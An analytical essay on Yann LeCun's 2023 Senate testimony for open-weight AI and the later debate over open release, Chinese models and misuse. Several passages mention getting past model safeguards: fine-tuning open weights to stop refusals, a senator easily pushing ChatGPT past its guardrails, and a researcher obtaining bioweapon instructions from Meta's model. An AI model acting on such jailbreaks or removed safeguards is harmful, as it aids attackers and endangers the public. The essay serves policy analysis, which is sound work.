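# Yann LeCun's September 2023 Senate testimony in defence of open-source AI

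## The hearing, its witnesses and the Llama models

On 19 September 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that technology companies should share their basic AI models openly. Large language models had reached the general public less than a year earlier with OpenAI's ChatGPT. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next words, which lets them answer questions or write code. OpenAI kept its best models on its own servers, while Meta had let outsiders download its Llama models. The senators asked whether Meta's approach also helped China's military and intelligence services, or people who might use AI to undermine elections or financial markets. Governments are still debating who benefits from open release, now for models far more capable than the ones LeCun defended.

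The committee oversees the US intelligence agencies and usually meets behind closed doors; Axios' *Senate Intel gets in on the AI conversation* (2023) called this a rare open hearing. The printed record, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is subtitled "Addressing the National Security Implications of AI" and lists fourteen senators as present. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, chaired the hearing. He said at the outset that publishing the details of highly capable models helped foreign governments as well as startups and university researchers, and that Congress could not repeat its failure over social media. The remark about social media was somewhat pointed with a Meta executive testifying, since the same committee had investigated Russian interference through social media in the 2016 election. The vice chairman, Marco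 Rubio, a Florida Republican, worried instead about whether the United States could accept limits on its own AI if an adversary accepted none.

LeCun had more scientific standing than most company witnesses. In his prepared statement to the committee, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) wrote that he joined Bell Labs in 1988, after a doctorate and a research post in Toronto. There he worked on convolutional neural networks, which later became the dominant method for getting computers to recognise images. He had taught at New York University since 2003 and joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory, FAIR. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He also worked for the company whose release policy was in dispute, and he wrote that his work there did not involve developing products or policies.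 This limited some of his answers. Three times, when Ron Wyden asked about legislation and accountability and when Angus King asked about the liability of online publishers, LeCun offered to put the senators in touch with people who knew more.

Two academics testified alongside LeCun. Benjamin Jensen was a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and also taught at the Marine Corps University. In *Addressing the National Security Implications of AI*, Jensen suggested that AI's effect on national security might be "the central intelligence question facing our nation", but he focused mostly on whether analysts and officers are trained to use such tools at all. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, argued that inventing a technology first matters less than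 what he called diffusion capacity, a country's ability to spread the technology through its whole economy. Neither had come mainly to argue about open models, though Ding disagreed with LeCun about some of them when Warner pressed him.

### Weights, licences and access

Most people at the hearing used "open source" to mean almost any model that outsiders can download. Near the end, Jon Ossoff told LeCun that he was not entirely sure what LeCun was proposing, and this loose use of the term caused some of the confusion.

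A language model consists of code, which sets out the order of the calculations, and weights, which are the numbers used in them. The weights start out more or less random and are adjusted in training. The program predicts a hidden part of a stretch of text, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Repeated over a vast quantity of text, this produces weights that capture a great deal about language and the world. LeCun told the committee that LLaMA's code was "very simple and not particularly innovative". Other researchers wanted the weights, because only large companies could pay for the training.

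An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever conditions the licence attaches. Weights are expensive to produce but cost very little to copy. The largest version of LLaMA had 65 billion of them, which at two bytes each take up about 130 gigabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. Whoever has that file can run the model on their own machines without telling anyone. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose, to teach it a specialised task or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

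OpenAI, by contrast, kept ChatGPT's weights on its own servers. Users send text to those servers through a website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software connect to the model, and the servers send back an answer. OpenAI can therefore set rules, watch for abuse and cut a customer off, and Ding pointed out that developers in China could not use ChatGPT for this reason. The drawback for outside researchers is that they can send the model questions but cannot examine its internal workings.

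In the strict sense, "open source" describes software whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. A company can publish a model's weights and still fall well short of that standard, as Meta did with both of its releases.

### LLaMA, the leak and the senators' letter

Meta released the first model, LLaMA, in February 2023. LeCun told the committee that Meta vetted the people who could download it, reserved it for researchers and academics, and did not authorise commercial use. This was much more cautious than open release, but approved researchers still received the model's weights. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, where people could download it without Meta's approval. BitTorrent users pass files directly to one another, so there was no central server to shut down.

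On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread because it had so little protection. They also said Meta appeared to have failed to carry out "any meaningful risk assessment" beforehand. They complained that the documents published with the model said little about testing, apart from technical measurements of bias, and compared them unfavourably with what OpenAI had published about GPT-4. They also cited LeCun, by his job title, as saying that open models were key to Meta's commercial success.

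The senators' evidence of harm was thin. They reported that LLaMA wrote a note in which someone posing as the reader's son asked for money, which ChatGPT refused to write, and that LLaMA also produced answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. They were comparing a finished consumer product, which OpenAI had trained to refuse such requests, with a research model that Meta had trained mainly to continue text. The actual misuse they cited was people automating their conversations on the dating app Tinder. They conceded that the full scope of possible abuse was not yet known, and that criminals had already misused ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware and phishing. They based their charge about risk assessment on Meta's public papers, and in the first of their letter's nine questions they asked what assessments the company had made.

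The senators made a stronger argument elsewhere in the letter, that an owner who keeps a model on its servers can respond to abuse by changing the model, whereas a publicly released model stays available to bad actors permanently. This follows from how weights work and doesn't depend on the number of incidents. The senators therefore asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API or a restricted environment on its own machines, and whether it had a policy for deciding when a model was too capable to publish.

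The senators objected in their letter to how Meta had handled this release, not to openness itself. Blumenthal and Hawley called open source software and open data an extraordinary resource for science. They accepted that full access to a model permits research and testing that closed systems do not readily allow, and that many experts expect a larger community to find and fix more flaws. They also warned that concentrating AI expertise in a few companies could stifle competition and entrench the dominant firms. LeCun made much the same points three months later.

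### Llama 2 and its licence

In July 2023, two months before the hearing, Meta released Llama 2. This time, anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights and build commercial products on them for free. LeCun told the senators that Meta had tested this model much more before release than the first Llama.

Meta placed some restrictions on the use of Llama 2. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released had to request a separate licence, which affected only a handful of Meta's biggest rivals. Users could not use Llama 2 or its output to improve other large language models. An acceptable-use policy prohibited many other uses, including military work and espionage.

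The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, welcomed the wider access but objected to Meta's use of the term. Its definition forbids a licence to discriminate against any person or group, as Meta's user threshold does, or against any field of activity, as Meta's acceptable-use policy does. The objection bears on LeCun's argument because his prepared statement drew its precedents from software such as Linux and Apache, which Meta's largest competitors may use on the same terms as everyone else. Meta's own wording has varied. In a March 2024 filing with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, Meta (2024) called Llama 2 an "open foundation model" while making the case for "open source AI".

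The restrictions had a more practical weakness for an intelligence committee, because a licence only deters people who fear a lawsuit. A foreign spy service could ignore the ban on espionage and still have the same working model file as a university that followed the rules.

| Model | Who may hold the weights | Commercial use | Can the owner cut a user off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (February 2023) | Researchers Meta approved; after the leak, in practice anyone | Not allowed | Not once the user has a copy |
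| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Anyone who accepts the licence | Allowed, with a separate licence for the very largest companies | Meta can end the licence, but the copy still runs |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI only | On OpenAI's terms | Yes |

### A second hearing the same afternoon

While LeCun testified in the Hart building, another Senate panel heard a much darker account of AI in the Dirksen building next door. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) records that its Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight met at 2:31 p.m., one minute before Warner's committee. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, presided, with Mitt Romney of Utah as the senior Republican. The witnesses were Gregory Allen of CSIS; Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government; and Dewey Murdick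 of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The two sessions are easy to confuse because they shared a date and a subject, CSIS had a witness at each, and Senator James Lankford attended both.

Alstott's evidence makes the most useful comparison with LeCun's. He had worked on technology and national security at the White House and had no model to release. Like LeCun, he relied on the fact that anyone can copy published weights, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He told the subcommittee that once a developer puts a model online in its entirety, "proliferation essentially cannot be stopped". Hassan's first question at that hearing was about a researcher who had told senators the week before that his team had got instructions for developing a biological weapon from Meta's AI system.

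The two men spoke at the same time in neighbouring buildings, so neither could respond to the other. Any disagreement between them can only be found by comparing the two transcripts.

### What LeCun said about Llama, and where

LeCun's five-page prepared statement does not mention Llama or model weights. It refers in general terms to "open sourcing current AI tools", but does not say that Meta had released two language models or that one of them had spread beyond its intended audience in spring 2023.

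Senators brought up the models. Warner suggested that LLaMA, which the transcript spells "LAMA", might be why newcomers could now get a large language model for "pennies on the dollar". LeCun defended the releases later, when Martin Heinrich of New Mexico asked whether safety staff at Meta, or at any developer, could really judge if making a system open was a good idea. LeCun answered by describing what Meta had done. He was careful to say that LLaMA "was not made open source", and he presented the restricted release as a way for Meta to test what the system could be used for.

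LeCun did not mention the leak, and no senator asked him about it, although two of their colleagues had written to Meta's chief executive about it only fifteen weeks earlier. The leak affects how much weight his answer deserves, because the vetted release had lasted only days, and whatever Meta learned about LLaMA's uses over the following months came from a model that anyone could get. This was not the controlled trial he described, though it could count in his favour if little harm followed.

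The Senate Intelligence Committee sent Meta further questions after the hearing. The company's written response, dated 12 January 2024, takes up pages 58 to 67 of the printed record.

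## LeCun's case for releasing AI models openly

LeCun wanted AI companies to publish their trained models, as scientists publish their papers and many programmers publish their code. NYU's one-sentence notice of the hearing, *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*, quotes him in favour of freely exchanging "open source code, and trained models". It was the models that worried the senators. LeCun gave several reasons for including them, in his written statement and in answer to questions. Part of his case depends on the models being fairly weak, while another part would apply more strongly to very capable ones.

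### Models as shared infrastructure

When Warner asked how to widen access to AI while keeping guardrails, LeCun replied that the models released so far were "basic infrastructure" and not particularly useful until somebody customised them for a specific job. He compared them with the software behind the Internet. In his statement, LeCun wrote that all cloud computing services run on open-source programs such as Linux, as do most web browsers. On this view, dozens of companies could share a base model instead of each building their own, and compete on what they added to it. Universities and small firms that could never afford to train a model could also take part.

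LeCun told Warner that the Internet's infrastructure had started out commercial, and that open platforms won because they were safer and easier to customise. This is true of much server software, where Linux and Apache displaced commercial rivals, but less true of the Internet's protocols. These shared rules for how computers address and pass on data came out of publicly funded research. Ding agreed that openness made sense for protocols, but was less convinced about "specific, powerful models that might not be as close to this infrastructure layer".

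Unlike a protocol, which does nothing until someone builds on it, a language model can already write an essay or a computer program for anyone who asks. King demonstrated this at the hearing by reading out a poem about the committee in the style of Dr. Seuss, which ChatGPT had written in about four seconds. ChatGPT was a finished product, so the example fits LeCun's distinction between base and product. But Meta did not follow that distinction very closely itself, since in July it had released a ready-made chat version of Llama 2 alongside the base model.

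LeCun also expected the United States to gain the most from open release. LeCun wrote that releasing current tools would let Americans improve the models faster than adversaries could obtain and build on them. Everyone can download a public model at the same moment, so any American lead would have to come from using it better, and here LeCun relied on Ding's research on technology diffusion.

### The limits he set

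LeCun told the Senate Intelligence Committee that proprietary models had a role too, and that companies might build closed products on an open base. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether he was proposing a legal requirement or stating a preference, LeCun said that openness should "certainly not be mandated" but should not be "regulated out of existence" either.

LeCun accepted that some models should stay closed, but he gave no test for identifying them. He distinguished only between the base technology and the products, which is mainly a commercial distinction, and a dangerous ability could appear in either. He also went further with Ossoff than he had in his opening remarks. He said some people argued that future AI would be too dangerous to be accessible, but he believed that opening the basic technology was the way to make it safe. That view leaves little room for withholding a base model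 on safety grounds. When he accepted that some models should stay closed, he may have meant only that companies will sometimes have business reasons not to release one.

### Safety through many testers

LeCun also drew his safety argument from software. If anyone can examine a system, more people look for its faults, and he expected an "open community" to deal with them in public. This often works well for ordinary software, though not automatically. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, sat in public code for about two years before researchers found it in 2014. Programmers then repaired it quickly because they could identify the faulty lines, rewrite them and publish a new version, which website owners were keen to install.

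Weights are much harder to inspect than source code. The file contains billions of numbers, and no single line makes the model give dangerous advice. Outsiders mostly find faults by running the model and examining its output, which they can also do through an API. To fix a fault, the developer usually has to train the model further, which may hide the behaviour without removing it or disrupt other behaviour.

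The developer also cannot recall released copies, as Blumenthal and Hawley had warned. Old copies of software stay around too, but website owners patched OpenSSL because the flaw put their own sites at risk. Someone who downloaded a model to write malware has no reason to install a safer version.

Defenders of open models have a good reply to part of this, which is that more researchers need access to the weights because they are so hard to understand. With the weights, outsiders can trace what happens inside a model and measure how easily further training removes its safeguards, whereas an API shows them only the answers. Closed models also have faults that their owners miss. Warner himself complained that it had taken "very little push and pull" to get ChatGPT past its guardrails, and he saw this as an argument for openness because more friendly hackers would then test the system. What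 they learn can also improve the next model, even if old copies stay in circulation.

This reply is convincing for faults that hurt a model's own users, such as bias or invented facts, but weaker for deliberate misuse. In that case it holds only if defenders gain more from the release than attackers do, and nobody at the hearing had figures for either.

### How Meta tested Llama 2

LeCun gave his most detailed account of safety work in his answer to Heinrich. He described LLaMA's vetted release, without mentioning the leak, and then went through the process for Llama 2.

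LeCun said Meta had first removed the most toxic and controversial material from the training data. Responsible AI, a group independent of the team that had designed and trained the model, then spent thousands of hours red-teaming it (trying to make it produce dangerous or toxic output). Next, Meta gave limited access to white-hat hackers, who attack systems to improve them, at the DEF CON hacking conference. It fine-tuned the model "so that whatever was bad was fixed" and set up a bug bounty to reward people who reported weaknesses. LeCun added that Meta had constantly received feedback from the open-source community since the release.

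Parts of this account do not fit the public record. DEF CON ran from 10 to 13 August 2023, about three weeks after Meta had put Llama 2 online, so the hackers there could not have affected the decision to publish. Meta reported in its technical paper on Llama 2 that it left out some websites with a lot of personal information but did no further filtering, partly to make the model more useful for detecting hate speech. Meta also published the base model without the safety fine-tuning, which it applied only to the chat version. LeCun gave the senators no test results, including how often the testers had succeeded, and did not say what finding would have led Meta to hold the model back.

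LeCun also argued from experience, saying that other groups had been releasing open language models for three years before LLaMA and that "the harm has not materialized so far". This was reasonable evidence about models of that strength, but much less informative about stronger ones, which could do things that the earlier models had failed at.

### AI assistants and the Wikipedia comparison

In his final argument to Ossoff, LeCun asked him to imagine that AI reaches human-level intelligence and that everybody has an assistant, like a senator's staff but artificial and possibly smarter than their boss. People would deal with the digital world entirely through these assistants, and such systems would come to hold all human knowledge. "That cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous," he said. He argued that no single company could cover every language and culture, so a very wide range of people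 would have to contribute, as they do to Wikipedia.

The strongest part of his case is that a company that controlled most people's assistants could influence what they read and believe. This argument does not depend on the models being weak, because the concern grows as the assistants get better. But publishing weights does not by itself create anything like Wikipedia, where volunteers edit the same article that everyone else reads. People who downloaded Llama 2 could make their own versions, but Meta still decided what went into the next Llama.

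LeCun has since backed a project that comes closer to the comparison. According to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), he is chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, which aims to train a large model on data from different countries and companies without moving the data to a central server. Competition between several closed assistants would also prevent a monopoly, though each owner would still control its own assistant.

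### Were the models too limited to be dangerous?

Much of LeCun's reassurance in 2023 was based on what language models could not do. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, asked why everyone had suddenly started talking about AI when its roots went back to 1956. LeCun replied that people had expected each of a succession of new ideas to lead to machines as intelligent as humans, and had been wrong each time. He thought they were wrong about language models too. He told Warner that the models were fluent but could not reason or plan. He said they could retrieve plans from their training and adapt them, which he called "memory retrieval", but that machines could plan properly only in games such as Go, poker and Diplomacy.

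LeCun was more careful in his written statement, where he credited the models with "limited abilities to reason" and admitted that their success had surprised people in the field, including himself. To illustrate what the models lacked, he gave the example of a child who readily learns to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher. He suggested to Ossoff that human-level AI might come in a decade or two, but added that this estimate might be wrong.

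LeCun's conclusion that language models were too unreliable for defence work led to what Jensen called the first major disagreement among the witnesses. Jensen thought people underestimated how much of military planning consists of retrieving knowledge and talking a problem through until it is well defined. He had watched officers in his classroom use a model to help write their commander's intent, a commander's statement of an operation's purpose. He said basic language models could already help with some critical parts of planning.

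Jensen's point also matters for open release, though he did not apply it there. A model that cannot plan may still be useful to somebody who can, including somebody with bad intentions, because the person supplies the plan. So even if LeCun was right about reasoning, it did not follow that the models were safe to publish. LeCun never quite said that it did, and his statement accepted that people would use AI "for good and bad ends".

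### The record by late 2026

Later models have undermined the claim that language models cannot reason or plan. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour on its largely software tasks. A job that takes a skilled person several working days involves choosing an order of work, noticing mistakes and changing course. It is hard to see how a model could finish one without something very like planning.

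The results in mathematics are even harder to explain as memory retrieval. In *Le Jour où… « L'IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »*, an article for the magazine of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, the French mathematician Gabriel Peyré (2026) recounts that an OpenAI model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion in September 2026, and that a month later the company posted more than 700 manuscripts on hundreds of problems. On 20 November Anthropic published a proof, obtained with its model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. Braverman (2026) writes in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that AI has also proved the generalised form of the hypothesis. No model could have retrieved these proofs from its training data, because nobody had found them before.

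LeCun now makes an exception for these fields. Nam reported that LeCun, speaking in Seoul in October 2026, said language models excel at predictable sequences such as coding and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is much less predictable. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean report of the same event, 박 (2026) writes that LeCun said AI mostly replays existing knowledge outside mathematics and software. This position is much narrower than what he told the Senate. The word "predictable" also fits poorly with a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years.

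LeCun has been more consistent about the physical world, and he has more evidence for his views there. In 2023 he told Cornyn that "we don't have self-driving cars". That was too strong, because Waymo was already carrying passengers in cars without drivers. In November 2026 Fortune reported, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the company was giving more than half a million rides a week. But the same month California barred its cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. In Seoul LeCun spoke more precisely of "level five" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person can. These still do not exist, and neither do robots that can do the household chores a ten-year-old can do without training.

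LeCun's reaction to the Riemann proof was consistent with this. Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving, and Euronews' *Claude cracks famous maths problem, prompting safety warning from Meta* (2026) reported his warning against "a handover of society to AI". LeCun answered that an AI that still can't drive is "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence), as quoted by Imperatrice (2026) in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*.

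Later that month a Chinese technology site carried his argument from the quantity of data. In an interview clip described in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he puts the text used to train a large model at 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word fragments. At about three bytes each, that comes to roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and about two megabytes a second reach the brain through the optic nerve:

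16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

So a small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone as a model gets from nearly all the public text on the Internet. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The comparison shows how much experience text leaves out, but it counts raw data, and much of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next. It also doesn't establish a limit on how good a model can become at subjects that people do write about.

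Those subjects matter more than the dishwasher for the question of open release. A model needs to write software to help someone break into a computer network, and writing software is one of the two fields that LeCun now exempts from his criticism. He remains unworried, as Forlini (2026) reported that October in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. According to 박, he said in Seoul that developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. But users can train that safeguard out of an open-weight model.

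### Objective-driven AI

LeCun said at the hearing that he expected a different kind of system, which he called objective-driven AI, to replace language models, probably over the next decade. It would plan its whole answer to meet a goal and satisfy a set of constraints, or guardrails, whereas a language model produces one word after another. He told Warner that such systems would be easier to control and more secure than existing ones, though he couldn't say when they would appear.

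He is now trying to build them at his own company, AMI Labs. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end. The central component of his alternative is a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, describes how the system could use these predictions to look for a sequence of actions that leads to its goal before acting. It could also reject any sequence that would break a guardrail.

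If it works, this could make AI less likely to cause harm by accident, since the system would check the consequences of an action before taking it. It would do less to prevent misuse of an openly released version, because the guardrails would be part of the downloaded files and users could presumably change or remove them.

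## Whether open release helps rival states and criminals

The senators worried that foreign governments, criminals and propagandists would ignore Meta's rules. LeCun expected openness to keep the United States ahead of China, yet Chinese companies now publish the strongest open-weight models. He also expected little harm from misuse. Early studies supported him, but recent tests of AI models' hacking ability have weakened his case.

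### What China could gain from Llama

Warner warned the Senate Intelligence Committee about published models with foreign armed forces and spy agencies in mind, and he expected many of their tools to come from American companies. Rubio added, though not about open models in particular, that a government doesn't need the best model available to use one in deciding whether to start a war. If he is right, even a model a generation behind could matter to a rival.

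Lankford asked how Meta should handle partnerships with Chinese companies. LeCun answered that Meta did not operate in China because of the country's privacy rules and its control of information. When Lankford brought up Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, LeCun said it had installed Llama 2 and offered it through its cloud service outside China. The location made little difference, because people in China could also obtain the weights. Alibaba also depended less on Meta than the exchange suggested, since it had published the weights of its own language model, Qwen, the month before.

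Lankford worried more about sharing a technology while Americans were still inventing it. The United States works with Russia on the Space Station, he said, but would not have worked with the Soviet Union in the earliest days of rocketry. Ding had just given satellites as a counterexample. The United States relaxed its export controls on them after finding that Chinese companies could buy the parts from European suppliers. Lankford replied that satellites were a finished technology, whereas a research partner in AI would learn of each advance almost as soon as the Americans did. This objection applies more to joint laboratories than to Llama 2, which Meta published only after training it. But LeCun also wanted companies to share their papers and code, which help a rival build its next model.

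### Ding's case for running faster

LeCun deferred to Ding on China, having already relied on his research. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) contrasted diffusion capacity, the ability to spread technology widely, with innovation capacity, the ability to make breakthroughs first. He told the senators that the United States became the leading economy in the late nineteenth century because it adopted electricity and interchangeable parts more widely than its rivals. The CIA concluded in 1969 that the Soviet Union was falling further behind, despite its scientific achievements, because it was bad at spreading technology.

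Ding argued that China had a similar "diffusion deficit". To measure it, he used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on many indicators, and sorted some of those indicators into an innovation group and a diffusion group. The quality of a country's top three universities, for example, counted towards innovation, and links between universities and businesses counted towards diffusion. He then averaged the rankings in each group, so a lower number is better.

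| Ding's measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank for innovation | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Average rank for diffusion | 26.9 | 47.2 |
| Universities meeting his baseline for AI engineering, 2020–21 | 159 | 29 |
| Companies using cloud computing, 2018 | Over 85% | Less than half the US rate |

The striking figure for universities rests on a crude baseline. A university met it by employing at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. This shows whether anyone on the staff does serious AI research, but it is weak evidence of how many competent engineers graduate each year. The baseline also gives a huge Chinese department the same weight as a small American one.

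Ding described two policies towards China. Under "Fortress America", the United States would try to stop any technological secret from leaking. Under "run faster", which he preferred, it would accept some leaks because an open economy gains more from exchanging ideas than its rivals do. If China's main difficulty is putting models to use, one more free model won't help it much.

The theory can also support the opposite conclusion about open weights. Ding reported that Chinese developers had trouble making language models cheap enough for small and medium-sized businesses, and a free model is an obvious remedy. He also wrote that his testimony had less bearing on military power, the subject of Warner's question. An intelligence agency can benefit from a single working copy without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt the model. Ding's partial answer was that armed forces, too, often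 acquire a new system long before they can use it throughout their ranks. He preferred an API to open release for powerful models.

Others doubted that China was so far behind. In a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Huey-Meei Chang, a specialist on Chinese technology, cited the *Foreign Affairs* article in which Ding and two co-authors had put China's lag in language models at "years, not months". Chang argued that China was following rapidly and did not need to be at the cutting edge to win.

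### Jensen on people, bureaucracy and data

Jensen thought that owning a good model would make little difference by itself, and in his written testimony he imagined three situations in which a country with excellent models could still fail. In the first, an analyst disagrees with a model's warning about Chinese malware but cannot explain why, having never studied basic statistics. In the second, the Cuban Missile Crisis takes place in 2030, and models push leaders to act faster when they need to slow down. In the third, an enemy corrupts the data so that a model mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher.

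China would face the same difficulties, and Jensen noted that its army struggled to recruit and keep talented graduates. He thought central planning helped China concentrate its resources but made its systems brittle. He wrote that closed systems are more secure but "struggle to learn". He was writing about whole organisations, so this only indirectly supports open weights. His best example was Ukraine, where volunteers and software engineers retrained image-recognition models during the fighting instead of waiting for an official product. This required models they could alter.

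### Chinese models in American companies

Warner's prediction came true in a small way. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a research paper in which Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described adapting an early Llama model into a chatbot for military questions. The paper showed that the researchers had access to Llama and were interested in its military use, but not that the Chinese army had gained much. Meta called the use unauthorised and said that one outdated model was irrelevant given China's own spending on AI. Days later Meta lifted its ban on military use for US defence agencies and their contractors.

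From 2025 the more important development was that Chinese companies began to publish models that Americans wanted. DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention that January. In November the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to be the best Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, published in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The gap was then about six months, so Ding's estimate of "years, not months" no longer held.

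On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American use of Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used the models for tasks such as customer assistance and programming. According to the committees' report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), companies chose them because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American systems. The chairmen compared the Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove.

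The chairmen also cited federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used fake accounts to collect the outputs of leading closed American models and copy their abilities. If the findings are right, keeping weights on a company's own servers protected its lead less well than Ding had hoped in 2023.

LeCun was right that companies would build on shared open models, but he assumed that Americans would supply them. He wanted the basic models to be "developed here" and to reflect American values. The House report found that the United States lacked an open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. The best American models were still ahead, but their owners kept them closed, so openness cannot explain their lead.

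Ding's theory suggests a less gloomy reading. American companies adopted a foreign invention quickly, as companies in a country with high diffusion capacity would. Ding cited an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. The chairmen feared dependence, and noted that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Beijing could not take back copies that companies already had. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists this reliability among the benefits of open weights. But companies would still need Beijing's permission to use newer models.

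Few in Congress seem to have concluded from this that American companies should stop publishing models. One of the chairmen's twelve recommendations was an American open-weight initiative. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) presented the danger as a forced choice between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) had already reported in September on legislation to promote American open models, which LeCun would probably have welcomed, and to publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

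### Elections, markets and watermarks

Warner thought the most immediate dangers of AI were a loss of trust in elections and in financial markets. He said the law already forbade people to deceive investors, but cheats once had to work one case at a time, while AI could produce deepfakes and false company filings in almost unlimited numbers. He pointed out that the world punishes the use of poison gas more severely than shooting, though both kill, and asked whether market manipulation with AI deserved a heavier penalty too. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon had spread online, and American share prices briefly dipped.

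LeCun replied that AI was also the best defence. He said social networks used it to find terrorist propaganda and attempts to corrupt elections, and that people with good intentions had more resources and education than people with bad ones. He also argued that the main problem with misinformation was spreading it, not making it, and credited this view to Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. This supports the case for open models, because publishing one makes false material easier to produce but doesn't give anyone an audience for it.

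King asked about watermarks, hidden signals that let software recognise an AI-generated picture. LeCun said they were feasible for images, video and audio if the whole industry adopted a common standard, but that text was much harder to watermark. Researchers had tried adjusting how often a model uses particular words, but the results were "very far from perfect", so he thought the person who posts a text must take responsibility for it.

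Lankford pointed out that a common standard would be hard to enforce abroad, since the United Arab Emirates had also published an open model and Congress could not regulate the Emiratis. Open weights make a standard hard to enforce within the United States too. The owner of a hosted image generator can mark every picture it makes, but the publisher of an open one relies on users to keep the marking in place, which propagandists have no reason to do.

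The evidence from the 2024 elections mostly supported LeCun. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive, and that people could have made the rest cheaply without AI. These findings are less reassuring now that convincing video takes so little effort to make, and they don't cover markets.

### Marginal risk and biological weapons

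Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison with older methods is an example of assessing marginal risk, the harm a released model adds beyond what existing tools allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which they wrote with a large group of colleagues in 2024, proposed this as the test for open models. An assessor names a specific threat, works out how serious it already is and how well existing defences cope, and only then asks what the model changes. A model that repeats what a search engine would find adds very little, however alarming its answers look. By this standard, the answers Blumenthal and Hawley collected from LLaMA were poor evidence of danger. LeCun did not make this comparison either when he remarked that no harm had materialised.

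The stakes seemed highest in biology. At the other hearing that afternoon, Alstott (2023) warned in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* that existing models could already help terrorists with biological attacks that would cause pandemics. He expected better models to lower the barriers until one person could kill millions, while machines for making genetic material became cheaper and more common. He also pointed out that nobody can stop a published model from spreading, which needs no experiment to support it. His claim about existing models does need experimental evidence, and he gave none in his statement.

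About four months later, Alstott's own organisation, RAND, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest. In their experiment, about a dozen teams, mostly of three people, played attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others could also use a language model. They had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Experts who did not know which teams had used a model judged how workable the plans were, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without one.

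This experiment was a proper test of marginal risk, and its result went against the more alarming reading of Alstott's testimony. A model can assist with a plan without improving it any more than the internet would. But an experiment with so few teams could easily miss a modest effect, and this one covered planning, not laboratory work, and used models from 2023.

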